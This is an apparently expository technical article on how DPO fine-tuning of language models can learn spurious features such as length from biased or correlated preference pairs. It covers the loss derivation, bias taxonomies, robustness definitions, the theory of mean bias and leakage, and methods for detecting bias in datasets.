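# Training on biased preference pairs: how robust DPO and its alternatives are

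## Preference pairs, DPO and the kinds of bias

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

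A preference label records which response won but not why. The chosen response may be more accurate, but it may also be longer, more flattering or written by a different model. A model trained on enough such pairs can learn to favour length or flattery for its own sake. Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO and its training data to address this, and they often call the result robust. How much "robust" means depends on what is wrong with the pairs and what the test measures.

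### From comparisons to a loss

In the standard procedure, a developer starts with a model already trained on good demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning), samples two responses from it for each prompt, and asks annotators which is better. The annotator can be a program. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 film-review openings and used a sentiment classifier to label all six pairs per opening. Many projects skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from quite different models. Silkie, a dataset of image-and-text comparisons, contains responses from 12 models.

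DPO assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either of two responses with equal rewards, and has an 88% chance of preferring the better one when the reward gap is 2. Choosing the lower-reward response 12 times in 100 at that gap is therefore consistent with the model, and DPO needs no correction for it. Labelling errors add disagreement beyond what the model predicts.

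RLHF looks for the policy (the language model, viewed as a distribution over responses) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and discourages collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

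This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by its exponentiated reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big).$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to estimate in practice. DPO avoids it by solving the equation for the reward:

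$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Only log-probabilities under the two models remain, and both are cheap to compute. Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss, with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \sigma(m)], \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

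The reward in this derivation is whatever function best explains the labels. If length helps to explain them, the fitted reward includes length.

### The margin and the weight of a pair

The margin $m$ is the difference between two implicit rewards, each equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference policy. A positive margin means that training has increased the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The model may still give the rejected response the higher probability. At the first step, the trained model and the reference policy are identical, so every margin is zero.

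A margin is hard to interpret without knowing $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, a margin of 2 means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. At 0.5, the factor is about 55. The larger factor is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens.

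The gradient of the loss shows how much each pair contributes to an update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big].$$

A step against this gradient makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m) = 1-\sigma(m)$ is the weight of the pair.

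| Margin | Loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Weight, $1-\sigma(m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (model agrees with the label) | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 (model is indifferent) | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 (model disagrees with the label) | 2.127 | 0.881 |

A pair with a margin of −2 has about 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2. On clean data this is useful because it focuses training on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

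The same weighting does harm when labels are wrong. Suppose the model has learned to rank a pair correctly but the label is reversed. The margin computed from that label is negative, so the mislabeled pair gets as much weight as a correctly labeled pair that the model has yet to learn. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, where they say that binary cross-entropy losses, which include DPO, converge quickly and tend to overfit noisy labels.

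The weighting has a different effect when a feature such as length predicts the label without making a response better. If a model relies on length, most pairs have a clearly positive margin and their weights shrink, while pairs in which the shorter response won keep large weights and counteract that reliance. The correction is stronger when the dataset contains more of these exceptions, and close to zero when it contains almost none.

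### Four faults in preference data

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) divides the features of a response into core features, which the true preference depends on, and spurious features, which may correlate with the preference in the training pairs but need not after deployment. This division makes it easier to separate four problems that papers tend to group together as "noise" or "bias".

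Random flips are the simplest kind of bias. For example, an annotator might click the wrong button on one pair in ten, regardless of what the responses contain. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models this as reversing the true label with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ below one half. If the better response would win with probability $p$ on clean data, it wins with probability $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$ in the developer's data. For $p = 0.88$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.80, so the preference is weaker but still favors the same response. Random flips weaken every pattern in the labels by the same proportion and create no new patterns.

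Label flips do more harm when their rate depends on the content of the pair. An annotator comparing two long legal memos tires and makes more mistakes than one comparing two short jokes. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that a fixed error rate is unrealistic for this reason. They instead estimate a flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model) and their implicit rewards. For some kinds of pair, this probability can exceed one half. With $p = 0.88$ and a flip probability of 0.6, the better response wins only 42% of the time, so collecting more labels on such pairs reinforces the preference for the worse response.

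Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, describe a related case as a mixture in which some labels follow the true preference and the rest follow a biased one, such as a taste for long answers. An annotator with that taste still labels a pair correctly when the longer response is better. All the errors fall on pairs in which the shorter response is better, so length predicts the label better than it should. Because the two kinds of flip behave differently, an experiment on one is weak evidence about the other. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports them separately, with the content-dependent flips designed to imitate an annotator bias tied to an irrelevant feature.

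Preference pairs can also be biased when every label is correct, if the chosen responses share a spurious feature. Suppose an annotator always picks the more accurate of two answers to a medical question, and the more accurate answers tend to be longer. Length then predicts the label, so a model can lower its DPO loss by making long answers more probable. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified class of policies that reliance on spurious features generally persists even with unlimited data.

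Methods that look for wrong labels would find none here, because a second annotator would confirm every label. The correct estimate of the flip rate is therefore zero, so the corrected losses of Chowdhury and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues both reduce exactly to the DPO loss. A developer can still set the rate above zero, but neither correction distinguishes a long answer from an accurate one.

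The usual classifications make this fault easy to overlook. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts data-quality problems into differences between annotators, pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart, and noise. It lists length bias elsewhere, as a property of the model.

Multimodal preference pairs have a flaw of their own, because an annotator or a model can sometimes rank the responses without one of the inputs. For example, a pair might ask what is on the table in a photograph of a kitchen. The chosen response lists a cup and a plate, and the rejected one describes a cup drinking its own coffee. The label is correct, but anyone could guess it without the photograph because the rejected response is absurd. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't encourage the model to use the image.

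Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested how much the images contribute to DPO training. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small image-and-text model, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, once as usual and once with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a benchmark for invented visual details, the model trained without images scored about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. Ordinary DPO raised the untrained model's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale that runs to six, so the comparison concerns a small gain on one small model. Still, it suggests that DPO learned mostly from the text in these pairs.

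The resulting behaviour is modality bias, which means relying on one kind of input at the expense of another. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model is given a picture of a polar bear and asked whether the bear is white, but it answers from the general association of bears with brown.

One dataset can have several of these faults, and different faults can produce the same symptom. If chosen responses are longer on average, the annotators may have favoured length, or the better answers may have needed more words. Counting tokens cannot show which explanation is right, so someone has to judge a sample of the pairs again with length held fixed.

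### What papers mean by "robust"

Papers that propose a robust objective use the word in at least three senses, often without saying which.

In one sense, a loss is robust if minimising it on noisy labels leads to the same policy, or at least the same ranking of responses, as minimising it on clean ones. Chowdhury and colleagues prove such a result for their loss, which equals the clean DPO loss when averaged over random label flips, provided the developer knows the flip rate. Zhang and colleagues use a similar definition, under which a robust loss minimises risk similarly with and without noise.

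In another, empirical sense, robustness is how little performance falls as experimenters reverse a growing share of the training labels. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* that DPO learned more slowly with 10% and 30% of the pairs reversed, and that at 40% even a lower $\beta$ did not restore the performance of clean training. They also count low-quality responses as noise, which they call pointwise noise, so "robust to noise" in their paper covers more than labels. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% rise in the flip rate can cut the win rate by 30%.

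In the remaining sense, a model is robust if it still prefers better responses after the data shifts and the spurious feature no longer predicts quality. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post that accompanies the paper by Moya and colleagues, reports training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right choice, but irrelevant details such as the street number and the size of the lobby correlated with it almost perfectly (0.99). The model chose correctly in 92% of cases while the correlation held. Accuracy fell to 74% on test pairs without the correlation and to 64% on pairs where the irrelevant details pointed to the worse hotel.

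A method can succeed in the first two senses and still fail under such a shift. Suppose the longer response is better in 90% of the training pairs and a model has learned only to prefer the longer one. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, the longer response is still labeled better in 74% of the pairs, so the model learns the same rule. Its ranking therefore matches the one it would have learned from clean labels. Its accuracy on test pairs from the same source stays at 90%, so its degradation curve is flat. On a reversed test set, where the shorter response is better in 90% of pairs, its accuracy is 10%.

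There is some evidence of the same gap in trained language models. Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data in which 30% or 50% of the pairs were biased towards length, and compared several objectives on 150 prompts. Models trained with the loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which was designed for random flips, gave longer answers than those trained with plain DPO, averaging 450 tokens against 407 at 30% bias and 472 against 418 at 50%. They also had the best win rates, 57% and 58%, against 36% and 35% for DPO. GPT-4 was the judge, so if it favours long answers, the win rates are also biased towards length. Conservative DPO, a related loss, led to shorter answers and lower win rates than DPO, so noise-robust losses do not all shift answer length in the same direction. The bias in this experiment also depended on content, so the proof by Chowdhury and colleagues does not cover it.

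## How DPO learns a bias from correctly labelled pairs

According to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, DPO trains a model to give weight to every feature that correlates with quality in the training pairs, even if every label is correct. The claim is based on a paper by Moya and colleagues, who work out where DPO training converges for a simple kind of policy. Their algebra is sound, but correctly labelled pairs don't always produce a bias. The model learns a length bias only if length helps predict the label beyond what the core features can explain.

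### A policy with fixed features

Moya and colleagues describe each response by a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, its features. Some are core features, such as accuracy, and the rest are spurious, such as length. The policy is log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big).$$

Each feature has one weight in $\theta$, and a response becomes more probable as its weighted sum of features rises. Training changes the weights but not the features.

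The DPO margin then takes a simple form. Let $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ be the feature difference between the chosen and the rejected response, and let $\tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the change in the weights since training began. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves

$$m = \beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log\sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)].$$

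This is logistic regression on feature differences. Training a reward model for RLHF is the same problem with $\beta = 1$ and all reference weights set to zero, so the results below apply to reward models too.

By assumption, human preferences stay the same if someone alters only the spurious features of a response. The true reward therefore gives length a weight of zero, and DPO should leave the weight on length where it was. (A taste for length that the starting model already had would survive even then.)

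### The first update and the equilibrium

At the first step every margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half. The average gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi].$$

The vector $\mu$ contains the average difference between chosen and rejected responses on each feature. If chosen responses are longer on average, the first update raises the weight on length, even if length influenced no annotator, because that update depends only on the average differences.

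As training proceeds, pairs that the model ranks correctly lose weight. For small margins the weight of a pair is roughly $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ measures how much the two responses in a pair differ on each feature. The off-diagonal entries measure how far two features differ in the same direction, for instance whether the chosen response tends to be longer in the pairs where it is also much more accurate. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

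$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

Fitting every margin to a target of 2 by least squares gives the same equation. So, in this approximation, DPO pushes the weights toward values that give all pairs a similar positive margin.

### Mean bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues derive their main theorem from this equation. If the spurious features differ on average between chosen and rejected responses, or if their differences correlate with differences in the core features, the equilibrium puts a nonzero weight on the spurious features, except in special cases where the terms cancel exactly. They call the effect of the average difference "mean bias" and the effect of the correlation "leakage".

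Two features are enough to show both effects. The numbers here are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper. Let accuracy be the core feature and length the spurious one, each scaled so that its mean squared difference is 1. The chosen response is on average 0.5 units more accurate and 0.3 units longer, and the average product of the two differences is 0.2:

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.2\\0.2 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

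The equilibrium weights, in units of $2/\beta$, satisfy $\theta_c + 0.2\,\theta_s = 0.5$ and $0.2\,\theta_c + \theta_s = 0.3$. The solution is $\theta_c = 0.458$ for accuracy and $\theta_s = 0.208$ for length. Without the length feature, accuracy would have a weight of 0.5, so relying on length also makes the model rely less on accuracy.

A weight of 0.208 has a large effect in practice. If two responses are equally accurate and one is longer by one unit, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the log-odds of the longer one rise by $20 \times 0.208 \approx 4.2$, which multiplies its odds against the shorter one by about 65.

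With one feature of each kind and this scaling, the theorem's formula for the weight on length is

$$\tilde\theta_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\Big[\underbrace{\frac{\mu_s}{1-c^2}}_{\text{mean bias}} - \underbrace{\frac{c\,\mu_c}{1-c^2}}_{\text{leakage}}\Big],$$

where $c$ is the off-diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. The table keeps $c = 0.2$ and the accuracy difference at 0.5, and varies only the average length difference.

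| Average length difference | Mean bias | Leakage | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.313 | −0.104 | 0.208 |
| 0.1 | 0.104 | −0.104 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.104 | −0.104 |

When accuracy and length rise together, the leakage term is negative, although the paper describes leakage as some of the weight on accuracy spilling over onto length. The least-squares view explains the sign. Pairs in which the chosen response is far more accurate get margins above the target, and in those pairs the chosen response also tends to be longer. A negative weight on length pulls their margins back down.

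Balancing a dataset's averages may not remove a bias. In the last row, chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, yet the model learns to prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own method, which cancels the average difference in style, but leakage remains where style and factual content correlate across pairs.

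### When the two effects cancel

In the middle row of the table, the chosen responses are longer on average, but the model learns no preference for length. Moya and colleagues allow for such cases but set them aside as coincidences that almost never occur (formally, a set of measure zero), although one standard model of annotation always produces this coincidence.

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is linear in accuracy and ignores length. Logistic regression is then the right model of their choices, and with unlimited data it recovers the true weights, including zero for length. Chosen responses are still longer on average, because accurate answers tend to be long, so the first update raises the weight on length and later updates undo that increase.

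The example illustrates the general condition. Given the correlation between the features, accuracy alone would account for an average length difference of $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The actual difference is 0.3, and the surplus of 0.2 produces the weight on length. The theorem takes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as given and doesn't assume that the labels are correct, so it applies whether or not annotators reward length. It therefore doesn't explain where a surplus could come from in a dataset with correct labels.

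One source of bias is the model's limited ability to judge quality. A small model cannot check every claim in a medical answer, so it can only roughly estimate accuracy. If accurate answers are usually longer, length carries information about accuracy that this estimate misses. Using length then helps the model predict the correct labels, which lowers the training loss.

The way developers collect pairs can also introduce bias. If all the chosen responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, any habit of the first model that the second lacks identifies the chosen response, even if every pair is labelled correctly. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports training behaviour that suggests pairs built from just two models contain such signals.

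Sometimes the data cannot separate a spurious feature from a core one. In a test of reward learning, Moya and colleagues built five items with three core features and one spurious feature, and generated labels from the core features alone. They drew comparisons from three pairs of items. One core feature differed in only one of these pairs, and the spurious feature differed by the same amount in that pair. It is impossible to tell from such data, however much there is, which of the two features affected the labels, and gradient descent starting from zero gives both the same weight. In the test, the weight on the spurious feature did not vanish as the number of comparisons grew.

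Stopping training early can also leave the model more dependent on length relative to accuracy. In the two-feature example, the weight on length is 60% of the weight on accuracy after the first step and 45% at equilibrium. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), which studies recommender systems, argues that the weight on a spurious feature of the environment keeps growing during training. The log-linear analysis supports this for the early steps, but the weight may level off or fall after that.

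### Why more data from the same source does not help

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training pairs and $Q$ the distribution of pairs in deployment. Write $\hat\theta$ for the weights learned from $n$ training pairs, $\theta_{\mathrm{train}}$ for the weights that unlimited pairs from $P$ would give, and $\theta_Q^\star$ for the best weights for deployment. If $J_Q$ is the average of $\log\sigma(m)$ over deployment pairs, so that higher is better, the shortfall of the trained model splits into two parts:

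$$J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^\star) - J_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{train}})}_{\text{shift error}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

Estimation error comes from a limited sample. Moya and colleagues prove an upper bound on it that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs. Quadrupling $n$ therefore halves the bound, apart from a small remainder due to regularisation. The proof requires bounded features and weights, small margins, and training pairs that vary enough in the same directions as deployment pairs.

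Shift error does not contain $n$. More pairs from $P$ bring $\hat\theta$ closer to $\theta_{\mathrm{train}}$, and if $\theta_{\mathrm{train}}$ puts weight on length, a larger dataset only estimates that weight more precisely. When the core features behave the same way in deployment as in training, the change in the objective is approximately

$$J_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{train}}) - J_P(\theta_{\mathrm{train}}) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{(Q)} - \mu_s^{(P)}\big).$$

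Relying on length does no harm as long as length keeps its relation to quality. In the two-feature example, the average margin on training pairs is 0.58, with 0.46 from accuracy and 0.12 from length. If better and worse responses have the same average length, length contributes nothing and the average margin falls to 0.46. If better responses are on average 0.3 units shorter than worse ones, length contributes −0.12 and the margin falls to 0.33.

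In the middle case, the average margin doesn't show all of the damage. Length still varies between responses even when it carries no information, and the model's scores still depend on it. In the example, this adds noise to the margins with a root mean square of 0.42, nearly as large as the average margin. The noise can reverse the ranking when the difference in accuracy is small, so a system that always outputs its highest-scoring response may pick a different one because of its length.

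A reversal could happen in programming tasks. The correct solutions in a training set might come from experts who write long, careful programs, but among beginners, the long programs may be the wrong ones. Training on ten times as many expert solutions would not prepare the model for beginners' programs. Adding pairs in which the shorter program is correct would, because those pairs change $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. *Selective Tie Learning* builds on this analysis and uses the same reasoning to motivate training on ties, which adds comparisons where only spurious features differ.

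### Tests in log-linear models

With synthetic data, the experimenter knows which features are spurious and can read their weights directly. Moya and colleagues ran DPO with stochastic gradient descent on log-linear models with five core and five spurious features, using 10,000 pairs, $\beta = 0.5$ and 15,000 update steps. They repeated each run with 30 random seeds and tracked the largest margin in a fixed sample of 1,000 pairs, because the formula for the equilibrium assumes margins stay well below 1. They generated the pairs in three ways.

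| How the pairs arose | Largest margin | Size of the spurious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Feature differences sampled directly, with a nonzero mean | Below 1 throughout | Rose to about the predicted value |
| Annotator judged core features only; core and spurious features correlated | Rose past 1 | Overshot, then drifted down, and ended above the prediction |
| Annotator judged core and spurious features | Well above 1 | Exceeded the prediction, but matched a corrected version |

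The top row confirms the formula where its assumptions hold. It tests the algebra, since the experimenters chose the mean difference themselves and used no annotator. In the bottom row, the annotator rewarded the spurious features, so those labels contain the bias from the start.

The middle row comes closest to a dataset with correct labels, and it supports the theorem least. The paper attributes the gap between prediction and result to margins that had grown too large for the approximation. Cancellation would also produce a rise followed by a decline, because the first updates follow the average difference and the later ones undo the weight on the spurious features. It is unclear whether the weights would have reached zero with more steps, and 10,000 pairs would leave some random error in any case.

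A separate experiment tested the claim about data quantity. Core and spurious features were correlated at 0.75 in training, and the spurious features changed sign at test time. The experiment used 20 seeds and 20,000 test pairs for each distribution. As the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy rose slightly on pairs from the training distribution but levelled off just below 50%, the rate of random guessing, on the shifted pairs. The estimation error fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the total shortfall settled at the level of the shift error.

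This supports the decomposition but does not explain why the model relied on the spurious features. According to the listed settings, the labels depended only on core features, so an unrestricted model fit to unlimited data would ignore the spurious ones. The settings also cap the overall size of the weights, which can leave the model partly reliant on spurious features. But in a simple Gaussian version of the setup, a cap alone would not push accuracy below chance.

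### A test with a neural network

A neural network has no separate weight for length to inspect. To test whether the same behaviour appears in one, Moya and colleagues gave each response a hidden quality score and derived three kinds of input from it: ten core features equal to the score plus noise, ten spurious features correlated with the score at 0.9, and one shortcut feature with far less noise than the others (0.15, against 1.0). A fixed random network then mixed these features. A second, three-layer network learned to score responses from the mixed input, using a pairwise logistic loss like DPO's but no reference policy.

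The trained network was about 70 percentage points more accurate on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted. On a reversed test set, it was right only about 25% of the time, much worse than guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not change this accuracy, but adding ties to the training data raised it to about 70%.

Here the labels came from quality alone, so the network acquired the bias without any annotator favouring the spurious features. The shortcut measured quality with less noise than any core feature, so a network trained to predict the labels should use it. The core features would still have worked well together. If their noise is independent, the average of all ten ranks about 90% of pairs correctly before the scrambling. The experiment therefore shows that the network relies on a shortcut when the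 shortcut is unusually informative, and ordinary classifiers would probably do the same. It does not show how strong the effect is in a dataset where length is only a weak clue.

### What the assumptions exclude

The equilibrium formula requires small margins because it uses a linear approximation to the sigmoid. The approximation is off by less than 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, but by 0.12 at a margin of 2. Changing $\beta$ does not help, because the equilibrium weights are inversely proportional to $\beta$, which leaves the margins the same. Margins are small at equilibrium only if the features together predict the label weakly. The formula therefore does not apply to data in which chosen responses are easy to recognise, where a spurious feature is most worrying.

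Outside that range, the linear solution can get the direction of the result right but its size wrong. The two-feature example is already at the edge of the range, with a root-mean-square margin of 1.08. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the exact optimum is 0.647 for accuracy and 0.294 for length. Both are 41% above the linear solution, so their ratio is unchanged. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the linear formula also underestimated spurious weights at larger margins. Their correction replaces the slope of the sigmoid at zero with its average slope over the actual margins. It rescales all the weights equally, so it would not help if large margins changed the balance between core and spurious features. *Style-Debiased DPO* also relies on the small-margin range, but does so by limiting how far training can go.

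Assuming that features stay fixed is a stronger idealisation. Fine-tuning can change how a language model represents length or accuracy and which claims it treats as true, and reweighting a fixed list of features can't describe those changes. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* argues that the assumption is plausible, and roughly right, for light fine-tuning, because language models often represent features linearly and reweighting existing features may be the easiest way to lower the loss. Beyond the log-linear case, the paper claims only that the qualitative pattern persists in the neural network and in the hotel experiment with a small language model, and that the theory is useful for diagnosis. These tests all use synthetic preferences, and the paper names natural preference data as an important next step.

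The split between core and spurious features leaves out features that matter for some prompts but not others. Length is irrelevant to a question with a one-word answer, but it is part of the quality of a tutorial. No single weight on length can be right for both, and a weight of zero would be wrong for tutorials. The paper uses the split only to explain the mechanism, and its remedy does not require a list of spurious features.

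The split also assumes that someone can tell whether a response is good or only looks good. A reader of the post described a case where people can observe only how good a response looks, after either a careful or a quick inspection. The reply conceded that ties built from careful inspection can make a model rely less on what looks good at a glance, but cannot improve it beyond what careful inspection detects. In the analysis, any error that careful annotators share becomes part of the core features, so a weight on it does not count as a bias.

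## Finding the bias before training

A spurious feature can mislead DPO only if it helps predict the label, which a developer can measure before training. For a known feature such as length, this is mostly counting. Habits that nobody has thought to list are harder to find, and a model can learn some of them from pairs that each look harmless.

### Where bias enters

Human annotators' tastes and fatigue affect their labels. Model judges are cheaper but have their own biases. Curci and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, cite evidence that judges are influenced by length, formatting and how closely a response resembles their own writing. Neither source's labels can be treated as the true preference. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time.

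The models that write the responses are another source of bias, even when there is no judge. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, compares response lengths in preference pairs built in two ways. When GPT-4.1 judged the responses, the chosen one was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs. When the response from the larger of two models was always chosen, the figure was 564 tokens, because larger models write longer responses.

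### A classifier that sees one feature

Curci and colleagues test a feature by asking how well it predicts the label on its own. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response has the feature, say a bulleted list, and 0 if it does not. A classifier that sees only $f$ picks the response with the list and guesses when both or neither have one. Its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P\big(f(y_w) > f(y_l)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(f(y_w) = f(y_l)\big).$$

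Suppose one model writes every chosen response and uses lists with probability $p_{\text{chosen}}$, while another writes every rejected response and uses them with probability $p_{\text{rejected}}$. If the two models write independently,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = p_{\text{chosen}}(1-p_{\text{rejected}}) + \tfrac12\big[p_{\text{chosen}}\,p_{\text{rejected}} + (1-p_{\text{chosen}})(1-p_{\text{rejected}})\big].$$

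The products cancel, which leaves $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_{\text{chosen}} - p_{\text{rejected}})$. If lists are more common in rejected responses, the classifier can pick the response without one, so the general result is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big|p_{\text{chosen}} - p_{\text{rejected}}\big|.$$

With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the classifier is right 75% of the time:

| Which response has a list | Share of pairs | Contribution to accuracy |
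|---|---|---|
| Chosen only | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Rejected only | 0.06 | 0 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The paper assumes independence, but the result does not need it. Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to both rates and drop out of the difference. The formula therefore holds for any set of pairs, whoever wrote or labelled them, and a developer needs only two counts. (The difference between the rates is also the average feature difference, which Moya and colleagues call mean bias.)

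A count over the whole dataset can hide a bias, so each domain needs its own count. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems, where the rates are 0.8 and 0.3, and the other half are casual questions, where they are 0.3 and 0.8. Both overall rates are 0.55, so the classifier scores 50% on the whole dataset, but it scores 75% when fitted to each half separately. A language model can easily distinguish maths problems from casual questions, so it can learn the opposite bias in each.

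Predicting the label with accuracy above one half does not prove harm, and leakage is still possible at one half. Several features may also predict the label well together even if each predicts it weakly alone.

### The case for using two generators

The formula applies most directly to a cheap way of building preference data. A developer takes two models from the same family, samples one response from each for every prompt, and labels the larger model's response as chosen without anyone judging the pair.

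Geng and colleagues justify this with the delta learning hypothesis, which is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes, and even when supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses would make it worse.

Their main experiment is strong evidence. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it with DPO to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised the average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data raised it to 63.0, although that dataset used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o labels costing about $10,000. Labelling the larger model's response as better agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs, and relabelling all the pairs with GPT-4o did not improve the average, which was 62.9. A second starting model,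 OLMo-2-7B-SFT, gave a similar result.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher over those of a weaker one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities of the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher with the true parameters. Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_\Delta\rangle,$$

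where $e_0$ is the part of the student's direction that is pure error and $e_\Delta$ is the same part of the difference between the teachers. In high dimensions two randomly drawn errors are almost perpendicular, so the right-hand side is small. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of random teacher pairs suffice once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

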